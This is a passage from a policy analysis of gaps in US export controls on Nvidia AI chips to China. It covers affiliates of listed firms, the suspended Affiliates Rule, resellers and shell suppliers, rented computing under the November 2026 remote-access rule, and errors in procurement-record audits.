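The filing number is the strongest evidence, because it ties Changkuai's website to one particular company and an unrelated firm would probably not have it. One inventor's name might recur by coincidence, but the same three names appearing together on the patents of three companies in the same line of business is probably not a coincidence. The marketing text is weaker evidence, since server makers copy one another and may buy the same components.

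This evidence does not show who owns Changkuai or whether it has bought any Nvidia chips. Nvidia told The Wire China that firms in its partner network do not necessarily receive products from it. Changkuai, Hygon, Sugon and Nettrix did not respond to the publication's requests for comment. An auditor could reasonably call Changkuai a possible gap in the list and give the evidence to officials, who can demand sales records from Nvidia and its distributors.

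### Inspur, Aivres and Rithmax

Inspur, one of the world's largest server makers, was a close Nvidia partner when BIS put Inspur Group on the Entity List in 2023. Its subsidiaries stayed off the list for two more years, until BIS added six of them, five in China and one in Taiwan, on the same day as Nettrix, according to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*.

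The group's California business was not among those listed. After the 2023 listing, it changed its name to Aivres and kept the same offices and staff, according to Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation. From April 2024 to February 2026, Aivres shipped goods worth at least $5.6 billion to Southeast Asia, according to Asia Times, which also drew on the New York Times. Computers with Blackwell chips made up over $3 billion of that. Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, ultimately used the servers.

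Inspur Group owns only a third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia chips reached China*. The evidence against Aivres came from trade records. Chinese tenders would not have exposed the company, because the seller was American, the shipments went to Southeast Asia and the customers were private companies that don't publish their purchases.

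Rithmax, the trade name of Xiamen Yuanchou Intelligent Computing Technology, shares no known shareholder with Inspur. Xiamen city government funds own all of it, according to corporate records that WireScreen collects. Yet The Wire China found that its registration papers list telephone numbers that Inspur subsidiaries also use, and that it markets four of its servers with Inspur's wording. At least 22 inventors on its patent applications have the same names as inventors at an Inspur subsidiary. Rithmax also registered an office in Jinan, Inspur's home city, in a complex where an Inspur subsidiary has given an address.

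Twenty-two shared names can't be a coincidence, even though some Chinese names are common. A large part of an Inspur engineering team has very probably moved to Rithmax or works for both companies. Inspur may still direct the business, or a city government with industrial ambitions might reasonably have hired a team whose old employer had lost access to American chips. The patents fit both explanations, but the telephone numbers fit the first somewhat better.

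Reuters reported in July 2026 that Maginfra, a third firm in the same Jinan complex, had won a licence to buy H200s, so Washington does not always treat such proximity as disqualifying. Jinan's government owns Maginfra, which registered only in February 2025. Sharing an office complex is weak evidence of a tie to Inspur, and licensing officials may have looked for one and found none.

### iFlytek Digital

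BIS listed iFlytek, a speech-recognition company with a large part in Chinese state surveillance, in late 2019. Its subsidiary iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts in 2023 and 2024, more than any other private supplier in CSET's collection of military AI awards. One was for an "Intelligent Speech Processing and Translation System" and another was for a decision-support system.

By then iFlytek no longer owned the firm. McFaul and colleagues cite reports that iFlytek gave up its shares in 2021 and that iFlytek executives were the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership group. They treat this as a sign of continuing links, but still count the firm as a nontraditional vendor because it does not report state ownership.

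The case also affects list coverage. The listed suppliers that the study names won 130 of the 2,857 contracts, or 4.6 per cent. Counting iFlytek Digital as part of iFlytek would raise the total to 150 contracts, or 5.3 per cent. Because the firm still uses iFlytek's name, loose name matching would probably include it without anybody noticing.

### What the Affiliates Rule covers

BIS issued the Affiliates Rule to replace the "legally distinct" standard. Its 50 per cent test applies to the Entity List, the Military End User List and some parties under Treasury sanctions. A covered company would need a licence in every country, regardless of the country in its parent's entry, so the rule would cover both the Malaysian sales office and the Ecuadorian cable company.

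Exporters can currently check customers' names against the government's free Consolidated Screening List. BIS accepts that under the rule this list would no longer name every restricted company. Exporters would have an "affirmative duty" to establish who owns the other parties to a sale. Liability would be strict, so an exporter that sold to a covered company without a licence would be in breach even if it did not know who the owners were. BIS would consider that ignorance only when setting the penalty.

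An exporter may apply for a licence because it can't find out how large a listed owner's stake is. If officials find that the stake is under 50 per cent, they return the application with a note that no licence is required.

A stake below 50 per cent raises only a red flag, and only if it is "significant", a term BIS does not define. BIS also asked the public whether the 50 per cent threshold was too high.

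Covered companies can ask for a change to the parent's entry that excludes them. The committee that decides on listings adds names by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to modify an entry, so one department could block an exclusion.

The Affiliates Rule does not apply to companies in the United States, whoever owns them. This affects companies other than Aivres. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported in November that at least two Californian customers of Nvidia have Chinese owners. Those owners may not be listed, but the rule would not cover the two firms in either case.

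### The rule applied to the cases

The table shows how the rule would treat each company if BIS had not listed it by name.

| Company | Tied to | Known stake of listed owners | Would the rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's majority-owned foreign subsidiaries | Huawei | More than 50% | Yes |
| SMIC's three large unlisted subsidiaries | SMIC | More than 50% | Yes |
| Latamfiberhome | Fiberhome | 51% | Yes |
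| UNIC Capital | SMIC | 49.5% held directly | Probably not |
| Suma | Sugon | 30% until the sale, then none reported | No |
| Nettrix | Sugon | None reported | No |
| Changkuai | Hygon and Sugon | Not established | Only if listed firms hold half |
| Rithmax | Inspur | None, as Xiamen government funds own it | No |
| Aivres | Inspur | Inspur Group holds a third of its parent | No, because it is American |
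| iFlytek Digital | iFlytek | None reported since 2021 | No |

UNIC Capital, an investment firm that finances Chinese chipmaking, is the closest case. SMIC owns 49.5 per cent. The other large shareholder is Tsinghua Unigroup, in which the listed investment firm Wise Road Capital has 12.6 per cent. Before BIS published the rule, The Wire China multiplied Wise Road's stake through Unigroup, added it to SMIC's and arrived at 55.7 per cent. If BIS follows OFAC's method, as Davis Polk expects, Unigroup's shares will not count, because Wise Road owns far too little of Unigroup to make it a covered owner. UNIC would then fall half a percentage point short of the 50 per cent threshold.

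The rule would clearly cover Latamfiberhome and the subsidiaries of Huawei and SMIC, including new ones from the day the parent incorporated them. It would miss every server maker in the table except perhaps Changkuai. Those firms matter most to an audit of AI chips because they buy processors in bulk and resell them inside finished machines. They are linked to listed companies by people, products and sometimes a telephone number, so BIS would have to investigate each one and list it for its conduct, as it did with Nettrix.

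Listing a successor would at least cover more companies under the rule than it does now. An entry for Changkuai, for example, would also cover any company in which Changkuai owned a stake of 50% or more.

Only the rule's warning signs affect iFlytek Digital. iFlytek executives who personally own shares are not listed parties, so their holdings don't count towards the 50 per cent threshold. But BIS tells exporters to investigate ties such as the executives' positions at a listed company, and an exporter who found them might well decline the sale, though the rule would not require it to.

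### Six weeks in force, then a suspension

The rule took effect on 29 September 2025, and BIS suspended it from 10 November. It never applied in full, because a temporary licence that ran to the end of November let exporters keep selling to affiliates in close allied countries and to many joint ventures with American or allied partners. There is therefore almost no record of how exporters coped with the rule, or whether listed companies rearranged their shareholdings in response.

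The suspension followed trade talks between the United States and China, as the Chinese business outlet Caixin (2025) reported. Under the suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would remove the rule for a year and restore it automatically on 10 November 2026. A few days before that date, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, which DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treated as part of the same truce. BIS has put off considering the public comments on the rule, including any answers to its question about a lower threshold, until a future rulemaking.

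The suspension does not stop BIS from listing subsidiaries or successors by name. It only means that each one again needs its own entry.

### Closing an easy route

The main argument for the rule is that a listed company can set up a new subsidiary with some registration papers faster than the government can list it, which requires evidence, a vote by several departments and a published notice. BIS complains in the rule that it had to issue repeated notices to keep up with listed companies' new affiliates. Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under the Biden administration, called the lack of a 50 per cent rule "frustrating" in a Kharon webinar, because a listed company could so easily set up another subsidiary.

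With automatic coverage, the committee would also no longer have to track down every Huawei affiliate, and could spend more time on cases like Rithmax that require weighing patents and telephone numbers. BIS does not make exactly this argument, but it does expect to publish fewer notices.

Axelrod has also made the best argument against a rule based on ownership. He said in May 2025 that one division of a company may be dangerous and another not, but such a rule covers both. SMIC, for example, owns two private schools in Beijing and Shanghai that were founded for its employees' children and now take outside pupils and teach American Advanced Placement courses. The rule would put the schools under the same restrictions as the chip plants unless the committee voted unanimously to exclude them.

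The burden on exporters is harder to measure. BIS argued that firms already check ownership for OFAC's sanctions and could do the same for export controls. Thea Kendler, who oversaw licensing at BIS under President Biden, objected that "a lot of burden is being placed on industry" and doubted that companies were ready for it.

BIS's estimate understates the rule's burden because it counts only the time spent on licence applications. BIS calculated that suspending the rule for a year would save 245 applications at 29.7 minutes each, or about 121 hours for the whole country. Most of the work is checking customers who turn out to have no listed owner, and those checks never lead to an application.

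The estimate also seems low given WireScreen's count of 20,000 affiliates. If both numbers are right, exporters would file about one application a year for every 80 affiliates. Many of the affiliates have closed or buy nothing from American suppliers, and exporters who expect a refusal seldom apply. The low estimate may also mean that BIS expected most sales to covered companies to stop, and an estimate of paperwork does not include exporters' lost sales.

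Gaps in China's corporate records make the checks more expensive and less certain, and under the rule the exporter bears the risk. Careful exporters would refuse some legitimate customers, and a careless one might sell to a covered company and never find out.

### The trade truce

The objection that has kept the rule suspended concerns China's response. In November 2026 Beijing also prolonged two suspensions of its own. The first suspends a ban on exporting dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to 16 American organisations. It runs for two months from 10 November, almost exactly as long as the American extension, and the Chinese commerce ministry said it implemented what the two governments had agreed in trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The second suspends a near-total ban on exporting gallium,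 germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, along with stricter checks on graphite. It now lasts until 27 January 2027, according to Wang's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Chipmakers and arms manufacturers depend on several of these materials.

China's restrictions predate the Affiliates Rule, so they were not a response to it. The ban on gallium and the other materials dates from 2024, and the restrictions on the 16 organisations date from April 2025, months before BIS published the rule. The rule and the restrictions are better understood as measures that each side has agreed to hold back while talks continue. If the rule returned in January, Beijing could let its own measures return too, which would hurt American manufacturers even though the rule doesn't cover companies like Nettrix and Rithmax.

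Supporters could reply that Washington invites more pressure if it gives up a control under pressure, and that covering Huawei's and SMIC's subsidiaries would be enough to justify the Affiliates Rule. The benefit of covering them depends on what they buy. The rule would add little for advanced AI chips, which the product rules already control. It would matter more for chipmaking equipment, parts and ordinary electronics, where the need for a licence can still depend on whether the subsidiary itself is listed.

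## Resellers, shell companies and rented computing

Subsidiaries are one way for listed organisations to get American chips. Chinese procurement records also show listed universities ordering restricted chips from domestic suppliers under their own names, and renting time on chips that stay in someone else's data centre. Five investigations published between June and November 2026 cover these deals.

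The five are not fully independent of one another. The Wire China searched the database of its sister company, WireScreen, and C4ADS cites WireScreen for some company ownership information and for one of its four example notices. Only Reuters and Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, seem to have worked mainly from notices they found themselves.

### What listed buyers ordered

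WireScreen's study is by far the largest, with 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025. Its headline figure is 540 records that specify a chip model, but the A100, A800, H100 and H800 account for at most 322 of them (177 + 70 + 58 + 17), and for fewer if some records mention two models. At least 218 records, or 40 per cent, specify some other accelerator. WireScreen does not break these down in its announcement, and some may be older or weaker chips that an unlisted Chinese buyer could have bought legally.

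WireScreen also says the buyers span every major branch of the PLA, but the branches it lists do not include the army or the navy. It says the buyers are operational units, not academic ones. Its best example is a cyber unit that in 2023 ordered A100s and A800s together with security appliances from the American firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Juniper. WireScreen thinks the unit was building a range for practising attacks. That is plausible, since a unit would not normally need four rival brands to protect one network, but a unit training its own defenders might want the same mixture.

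Yet the largest contract in the study came from a university, the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2015. It awarded 395.99 million yuan (about $55 million) to Digital China, an IT distributor traded on the Shenzhen stock exchange, for a cluster of 474 linked computers, or nodes. The contract's value equals about a tenth of the $535.5 million total for the 2,090 priced AI-related awards that CSET collected for 2023 and 2024.

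The price works out at about 835,000 yuan a node. That might buy a server with eight A100s, but the total probably also pays for networking, storage and software, and some nodes may have no accelerators. WireScreen's announcement doesn't include the contract date or the type of chips in the cluster, and whether this is an enforcement gap in the advanced chip rules depends heavily on both. The university's listing is a separate ground for finding an enforcement gap, because it also covers less powerful equipment under American jurisdiction.

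For Reuters, Baptista reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying or renting restricted Nvidia chips through domestic suppliers. The review is small, but it gives prices.

| Buyer | What the record covers | Price in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University, management school | Two H200s | 874,700 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, cybersecurity school | Server with eight H200s, rented for seven months | 441,700 |
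| Northwestern Polytechnical, cybersecurity school | Server with eight H200s, rented for seven months | 441,000 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, another institute | At least 24 A100s, rented | 375,000 |
| Shenzhen University | Three H100s | 769,800 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | Server with one H100 | 355,000 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | Four A100s | 344,000 |

Northwestern Polytechnical has been on the Entity List since 2001. It chose Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology to supply the two H200s, and Reuters could not find contact details for the company. The listing covers the whole university, so it makes no legal difference that the buyer was the management school, which is unlikely to design missiles. Two H200s would suit a department that wants to run a fairly large language model for its staff.

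Under the product rules, the purchases in Shenzhen and Wuhan would be enforcement gaps even without a list, unless the chips entered China before the restriction took effect. That is plausible for the A100s but unlikely for the H100s.

C4ADS's count of restricted chips bought by universities and research institutes is also small. The group found at least 56, enough to fill seven ordinary eight-chip servers. The chips' average price was about 213,000 yuan.

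The four examples C4ADS publishes are weaker than its headline claim. Only one is an award for a named AI chip, the four A100s for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Peking University's Health Science Centre bought a bundle whose restricted item was a network switch. Minzu University of China bought a facial-recognition server for a classroom, with no chip specified. Shanghai Maritime University had only published a tender, for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards to help operate a container terminal remotely. C4ADS does not say whether its 56 "procured" chips include those twelve, but if they do, the number awarded is 44.

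### American chips under Chinese brands

WireScreen found that military units often asked for Nvidia chips inside Sugon or Inspur servers. BIS has listed both companies, so Nvidia can't lawfully sell them its restricted chips, and a firm further down the supply chain may be installing the chips in the servers. That firm would be the most useful one to identify. It might be the winning bidder, one of the bidder's suppliers, or a workshop that doesn't appear in any notice.

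A procurement notice can list the supplier's brand instead of the manufacturer's. In June 2026 the Shandong Computing Center, also known as the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, published the result of a tender for AI workstations and graphics cards. A Tianjin company, Qiyuan Jiasu, won with a bid of 148,500 yuan. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports that the notice gives the brand as Yixin, which belongs to Qiyuan Jiasu, but the models as "RTX5090" and "DGXSPark", both Nvidia products. A search for Nvidia in the brand field would miss this notice. The quantity is "one batch", so the notice doesn't show how many of either product the centre ordered.

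The RTX 5090 is a gaming card powerful enough to need a licence for export to China. Nvidia also makes weaker versions for the Chinese market, the RTX 5090 D and D v2, and a clerk could have left off the suffix by mistake. Nvidia's Chinese website advertises the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work, and lists local sales channels. The whole order might have been lawful if an ordinary university had placed it.

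BIS listed the Jinan centre in 2021, and Radio Free Asia concludes that it could not lawfully buy either product. This is clearly right for a standard RTX 5090. It is probably right for the Spark, but the law depends on where the goods come from. Kevin Wolf, an export controls lawyer, told The Wire China that anything made in or shipped from the United States needs a licence that BIS will refuse, whether it is "a toothbrush or server". Some less powerful products made abroad fall outside that rule, and the Jinan notice does not state the origin of the goods.

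This is one of the few cases in the 2026 investigations where the Entity List could restrict a purchase that the product rules don't, but the order was for only $22,000.

### Resellers in Nvidia's partner network

The Wire China checked the Chinese firms in Nvidia's published directory of almost 1,000 partners against award records and counted 23 that had won bids from buyers with military ties. It counted a buyer as having military ties if the buyer was on the Entity List, was a subsidiary of a defence contractor under American sanctions, or had its name concealed in the notice.

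Nineteen of the 23 had won bids from five of the Seven Sons universities. Four had won contracts from subsidiaries of two state-owned aerospace groups, the rocket maker CASC and the aircraft maker AVIC. Among the sellers The Wire China describes, Amax Information Technologies (Suzhou) was the most successful with the universities, winning more than 7 million yuan of contracts from four of the seven between 2023 and July 2026. Its largest contract, worth 3.25 million yuan, was to supply Nanjing University of Science and Technology with servers whose chips matched Nvidia's specifications. Amax's parent company is traded in Taiwan and gives its headquarters as Fremont, California.

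The count of 23 firms probably includes some it should not and misses others. The Wire China used the directory as it stood on the day of publication, so a firm that joined in 2025 counts even if its military contract dates from 2022, while a former partner such as Inspur does not. The count also leaves out firms missing from WireScreen's procurement data and sales to unlisted universities that do defence work.

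The study also has no comparison group. The Seven Sons are large technical universities that buy many computers, and any Chinese firm that sells servers to universities may well have sold to one of them. Showing that Nvidia's partners are unusually close to the military would require the same figure for other resellers, such as Dell's in China, and nobody has published it. Without that comparison, the finding supports only the narrower point that being an authorised partner does not guarantee that a firm avoids listed customers.

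C4ADS drew attention to regional resellers with no established right to sell Nvidia products. Both these resellers and Nvidia partners win contracts, so an auditor can't clear or condemn a company based on its partner status.

Nvidia replied to the headline number by saying that firms in the network do not necessarily receive its products, which is a fair point. Shandong Yiran, a partner that had supplied a naval aviation university and an unnamed military unit, told The Wire China that none of those deals included Nvidia products and that it had signed agreements not to sell Nvidia products to blacklisted customers.

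SinoInfo, a Beijing reseller with Nvidia's "elite" status, has posted a letter in which an Nvidia executive approves it to sell data-centre products in mainland China, subject to restrictions on end users. Just below the letter, SinoInfo lists its partners, including the state-owned missile makers CASC and CASIC. The page doesn't prove that SinoInfo sold chips to either of them, but Nvidia would hardly need procurement records to notice the list. Nvidia did not answer questions about how it had vetted SinoInfo.

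These records go back no further than the winning bidder. For its 2024 work with the New York Times, C4ADS also used trade data and found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan that were marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. The company had sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing. Trade data comes closer to the point where the goods leave lawful channels, but it does not indicate who the final user in China is. To connect a shipment to an award, an investigator would need a record that links the importer to the bidder.

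### Newly made and renamed suppliers

At the other end of WireScreen's 374 firms from Digital China are what it calls shell vehicles. A shell company has a legal existence but little or no business of its own. WireScreen describes firms with a single employee whose only commercial function is to bid for one listed buyer. It also found three recurring patterns in the registry records of suppliers:

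- A company's registered capital rises sharply, in one pattern 64-fold. Registered capital is the sum that shareholders commit to pay in, and it can rise well before any money arrives, so a large figure may make a tiny firm look substantial.
- A food trading company turns into a GPU distributor, with a new name, in a single day.
- Ownership changes hands in time with the buyer's procurement cycle.

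A renamed company is the easiest of these to trace because it keeps its Unified Social Credit Code, so the auditor can look up the old name and find the food business. A newly registered company has no history to check, and listing a single-employee firm might achieve very little because the firm is cheap to replace. Listing works better against a distributor that wants to keep its reputation, large staff and foreign suppliers.

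These patterns are suspicious, but each also has an ordinary explanation. Small Chinese firms often change their line of business, and many moved into AI hardware when it became profitable. Shareholders may put up more capital because the firm has won a large order. WireScreen's announcement does not give the number of the 374 firms that fit each pattern, or how common the patterns are among suppliers of unrelated goods, such as office furniture. Without both figures, it is impossible to tell whether the patterns distinguish smugglers from firms that simply saw a chance to make money.

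The claim that export controls caused the growth in shell companies also needs evidence of change over time. Costello, the study's author, writes that military buyers "increasingly relied" on intermediaries, shell firms and providers of rented computing, but WireScreen's public summaries contain no counts by year. The explanation is plausible, since failed tenders and shortages would push buyers towards less conventional sellers. However, the AI boom since 2022 would also have produced many new firms in this trade.

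### How rented computing works

The suppliers described so far all sell machines. Rented computing is access to chips in someone else's data centre, paid for by time or use. The customer sends a program and its data over a network, and software at the data centre runs the job on whichever chips are free and sends back the result. The chips stay where they are, and the provider still owns them when the contract ends.

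A check on shipments won't identify a military user who rents computing, because the exporter sells to the data centre or a reseller that supplies it, and customs papers list that buyer. The user's name appears in the provider's private accounts and sometimes in a procurement notice. For a military user in China, that notice may be the only public trace.

WireScreen found one such contract for the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force, which runs the armed forces' supplies, transport and hospitals. The force awarded a 20 million yuan framework agreement for GPU machine-hours to Paratera, a publicly traded company that pools computing capacity and resells it. Framework agreements normally set the terms on which units can order as needed, so the 20 million yuan may be a ceiling rather than the amount already spent.

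Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school paid 441,700 yuan to rent eight H200s for seven months, or about 11 yuan ($1.60) per chip per hour. At that rate, 20 million yuan would keep roughly 210 H200s running continuously for a year, which is a lot of computing for a logistics force and far more than any purchase in Reuters' review. The real figure could be quite different, because Paratera may supply cheaper chips and a "machine" may be a whole server.

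Renting is also cheap compared with buying. The university's management school paid about 437,000 yuan for each H200, while the cybersecurity school paid about 7,900 yuan a month to rent one. At that rate, the rent would take about 55 months to reach the price of the card, and it includes the server and presumably the electricity. A buyer with a seven-month project might rent even without export controls. The contracts covered temporary jobs, namely fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to new data, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

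Reuters found little information about where the rented servers operated, and they may have been in China, or in Malaysia or Singapore. The awards date from January 2026, the month BIS first allowed case-by-case licences for the H200, so licensed chips could hardly have reached a Chinese data centre by then. If the servers were in China, they were almost certainly there unlawfully, and the enforcement gap lies in the import of the chips. If they were in Malaysia or Singapore, the rental itself was probably lawful at the time.

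The PLA has also sought to rent chips through open tenders. In July 2024, according to McFaul and Bresnick, one unit requested 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 computing. A core-hour is one processor core working for an hour, so 10 million equals about 1,140 cores running for a year, which perhaps a dozen modern servers could supply. The Nvidia computing was in addition to the core-hours, and the published summary doesn't list its quantity.

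McFaul and Bresnick describe this as a PLA unit soliciting controlled hardware through an intermediary. That is true of the A100 but doubtful for the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017. The V100 does about 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 125 × 16, or 2,000, well under the main threshold of 4,800. A supplier could have met the tender with legally bought V100s. The notice is good evidence that the PLA looks for rented American computing, but weaker evidence that it looked for chips the supplier should not have had.

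Most of the tenders for AI chips in CSET's collection are for hardware to install on the buyer's own premises, and only a few ask for cloud computing. This fits the needs of an army, which may not want to send sensitive data to a commercial data centre. It might also reflect how CSET searched, if notices for computing services don't name the chip.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, American export rules largely did not cover rented computing. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that its regulations did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A supplier needed a licence to sell a chip to a Chinese company but could let the company use the same chip in Johor without one.

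The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the new rule, which took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the party doing so has "knowledge" that they are for a data centre that will give significant computing power to a company headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5, which includes China. It does not ban rental as such. In the regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking obvious questions. The bureau will review applications case by case.

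"Significant" means a total of more than 12,000,000 TPP across one data centre, or across several that operate as a linked whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s, or 2,400 A100s.

The rule also covers later changes of use. If an operator imports chips for its own customers in Singapore and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it then needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original export. Data centres already renting at this scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". In May, BIS guidance had assured bona fide operators that they did not need to stop using the chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about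 the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

Two other provisions affect the trade in rented computing. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. BIS chose these countries because of the risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. The second provision exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for users of social media and online shops, from the remote access requirement. This exemption looks hard to police because the same chips can also train language models, and a data centre operator may see little more than how heavily they are used.

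The threshold depends on where the customer or its parent has its headquarters and how much computing the customer gets, not on the Entity List. Below 12,000,000 TPP, the rule treats a listed defence university the same as an unlisted Chinese company. Northwestern Polytechnical's sixteen rented H200s come to about 253,000 TPP, 2 per cent of the threshold. Even the 210 H200s that the logistics force's money might rent would come to only 28 per cent.

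The total could still exceed the threshold if it includes all of a data centre's Chinese customers rather than just one. BIS's background text refers to access for "an entity", but Morrison Foerster writes of "companies" and advises operators to consider separating computing for Chinese customers from the rest, which would make more sense if BIS counts those customers together. Operators have until 19 January 2027 to comment, and many will presumably ask BIS to clarify this.

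### Data centres inside China

WireScreen places Paratera's chips in a data centre in China, so the rule would have to apply inside China to affect the logistics force's contract. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the rule's scope in three ways. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release, gives the aim as stopping circumvention through data centres "in third countries". (A presidential order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents.) The rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers", and the background section refers to data centres "wherever located".

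The rule's wording very probably covers a data centre in Guangzhou, although its stated purpose concerns places like Johor. China is overseas from the United States, and "wherever located" cannot naturally be read to exclude it. Morrison Foerster also describes the licence requirement as worldwide.

What it adds in Guangzhou depends on how the chips got there.

| Chips in a Chinese data centre that rents to Chinese customers | Position before the rule | What the rule adds |
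|---|---|---|
| H100s smuggled in after October 2022 | Already unlawful | Another violation, if rental exceeds the threshold |
| A800s that Nvidia sold lawfully in 2023 | Lawful to have | A licence requirement, if rental exceeds the threshold |
| H200s sold under a 2026 licence | Lawful, on condition that no barred party has remote access | Possibly little, as the exporter must already disclose remote users |
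| Any of these, with rental below the threshold | As above | Nothing |

A Chinese cloud company that bought 3,000 A800s in the summer of 2023 broke no rule. The A800 has the same processing performance as the A100, so renting out all 3,000 would provide about 15 million TPP, and the company would apparently need an American licence to continue. Few such companies seem likely to apply. BIS can't inspect their buildings, and the threat of future export restrictions means little to a company that has no prospect of buying American chips. The threat may matter more to firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, which have been approved to buy H200s and could lose that approval.

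For licensed H200s, the January 2026 policy is the stronger protection. It bars listed parties and military end users from remote access, so renting them even one H200 would break the exporter's certification. But the policy covers only chips sold under it, and few of those have reached the mainland. For the chips that the PLA and the Seven Sons seem to be renting, the binding rule is still the older ban on shipping them to China without a licence. By the time the rental contract began, that rule had already failed or had never applied.

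### Whether the PLA needs American chips

Efforts to block purchases and rentals are based on the assumption that American chips would help China's armed forces. Nvidia disputes this. Its spokesperson told The Wire China that China has "millions of domestic chips, more than enough for every military use". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that China did not need Nvidia chips "or American tech stacks" to build its military. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this conclusion because it earns money from every sale the government allows, while WireScreen and others who sell screening data have an interest in the opposite one.

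McFaul and Bresnick respond by citing tenders that name Nvidia chips. In addition to the laboratory's request for sixteen H100s, they cite a July 2025 request for a server with Nvidia H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system", which they think could be useful for modelling weapons. A buyer with more than enough domestic chips for every use would have little reason to specify Nvidia models in a tender.

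PLA tenders for American chips refute the claim that the PLA does not want them. Nvidia makes the stronger claim that the PLA doesn't need them, which is harder to test from a tender. A laboratory may ask for H100s because its programs run on Nvidia's software and would take months to adapt to Huawei's. If the H100s never came, it might lose those months, or it might borrow a colleague's Ascend chips and lose a week.

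The many tenders that require domestic technology support Nvidia's position less than they appear to. If some units meet a domestic requirement by buying a Chinese-brand server, such as an Inspur or Sugon, with Nvidia chips inside, a count of "domestic" purchases will exaggerate how far the PLA has moved away from American hardware. WireScreen's announcement does not give the number of notices that sought this combination.

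McFaul and Bresnick also argue that the PLA can benefit from American-designed chips without buying or renting them. Chinese military units are adopting language models from civilian companies, and some of the best of those models, including DeepSeek's, were trained on such chips. If Nvidia hardware made DeepSeek's models better, the PLA benefits from that hardware when it uses them. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and perform "intelligent attack". In August a PLA unit requested a DeepSeek system for translation, document drafting, flight path analysis and image comparison.

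That argument is the more important of the two for policy, because no list of military buyers and suppliers could address it. It supports limiting chip exports to China as a whole, but gives little reason to add another reseller to the Entity List. It also assumes that Chinese companies would have produced noticeably worse models without American chips, which the tenders can't test. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge reports that the Chinese AI company Zhipu trains on Huawei chips. A military unit that only wants translation and document drafting may not need the best model available, though one that wants to coordinate drones or find weaknesses in a network might care much more about model quality.

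## How wrong an audit can be

Published notices are incomplete, so errors in collecting them mostly cause an audit to undercount purchases. Misreading them mostly causes overcounting, because a request is easily mistaken for a delivery. Matching errors can make a coverage figure too high or too low, but an auditor can estimate and correct for them by checking some records by hand.

### Missing and withdrawn records

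Public collections contain no secret contracts, and some buyers conceal their names in public notices. The missing contracts are probably not a random sample. McFaul and colleagues point out that a firm that wins a public bid may later get access to contracts that the PLA doesn't advertise. Public notices may therefore over-represent newcomers, which are the firms least likely to be on a list, and small orders. If so, the lists cover somewhat more of the PLA's suppliers than an audit of the notices would show, especially by value, though nobody outside the Chinese system can measure how much more.

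Missing records can also make an audit overlook firms. CSET's collection lacks a set of notices from January to April 2023. If one of a firm's two contracts was in those notices, the firm would appear to have won only one, and the researchers looked closely only at firms with two or more.

Records also disappear after publication. The tenders behind CSET's study of the PLA's AI requests are no longer online. The PLA removed five penalty notices from a procurement page within three days of issuing them, according to NTD's *China’s Military Blacklists Elite Defense Universities*, an article from an outlet critical of Beijing. The notices punished bidders, including three of the Seven Sons universities, for misconduct. Some of the bids were for simulation software and algorithms for correlating intelligence data, so the notices were evidence of who wanted that work.

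Some web pages change after they are cited. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office used Chinese government websites as sources for a report on Xinjiang. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) recounts that officials then took down several of those sources and later restored them without the sensitive parts. An auditor who kept only a link would have no proof of what the page used to contain.

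Brussee also tested foreign access in November 2025 by requesting all 13,508 official Chinese government websites through home internet connections in 14 countries and territories. The share that loaded was 91.3 per cent from Shanghai, about two-thirds from Hong Kong and Taiwan, and less than half from everywhere else. Only about 10 per cent of the sites were deliberately blocking foreign visitors. Most of the other failures were time-outs, which he attributes mainly to poor connections into China. Anhui province has blocked foreign addresses consistently since October 2022, and the Supreme People's Court since September 2023.

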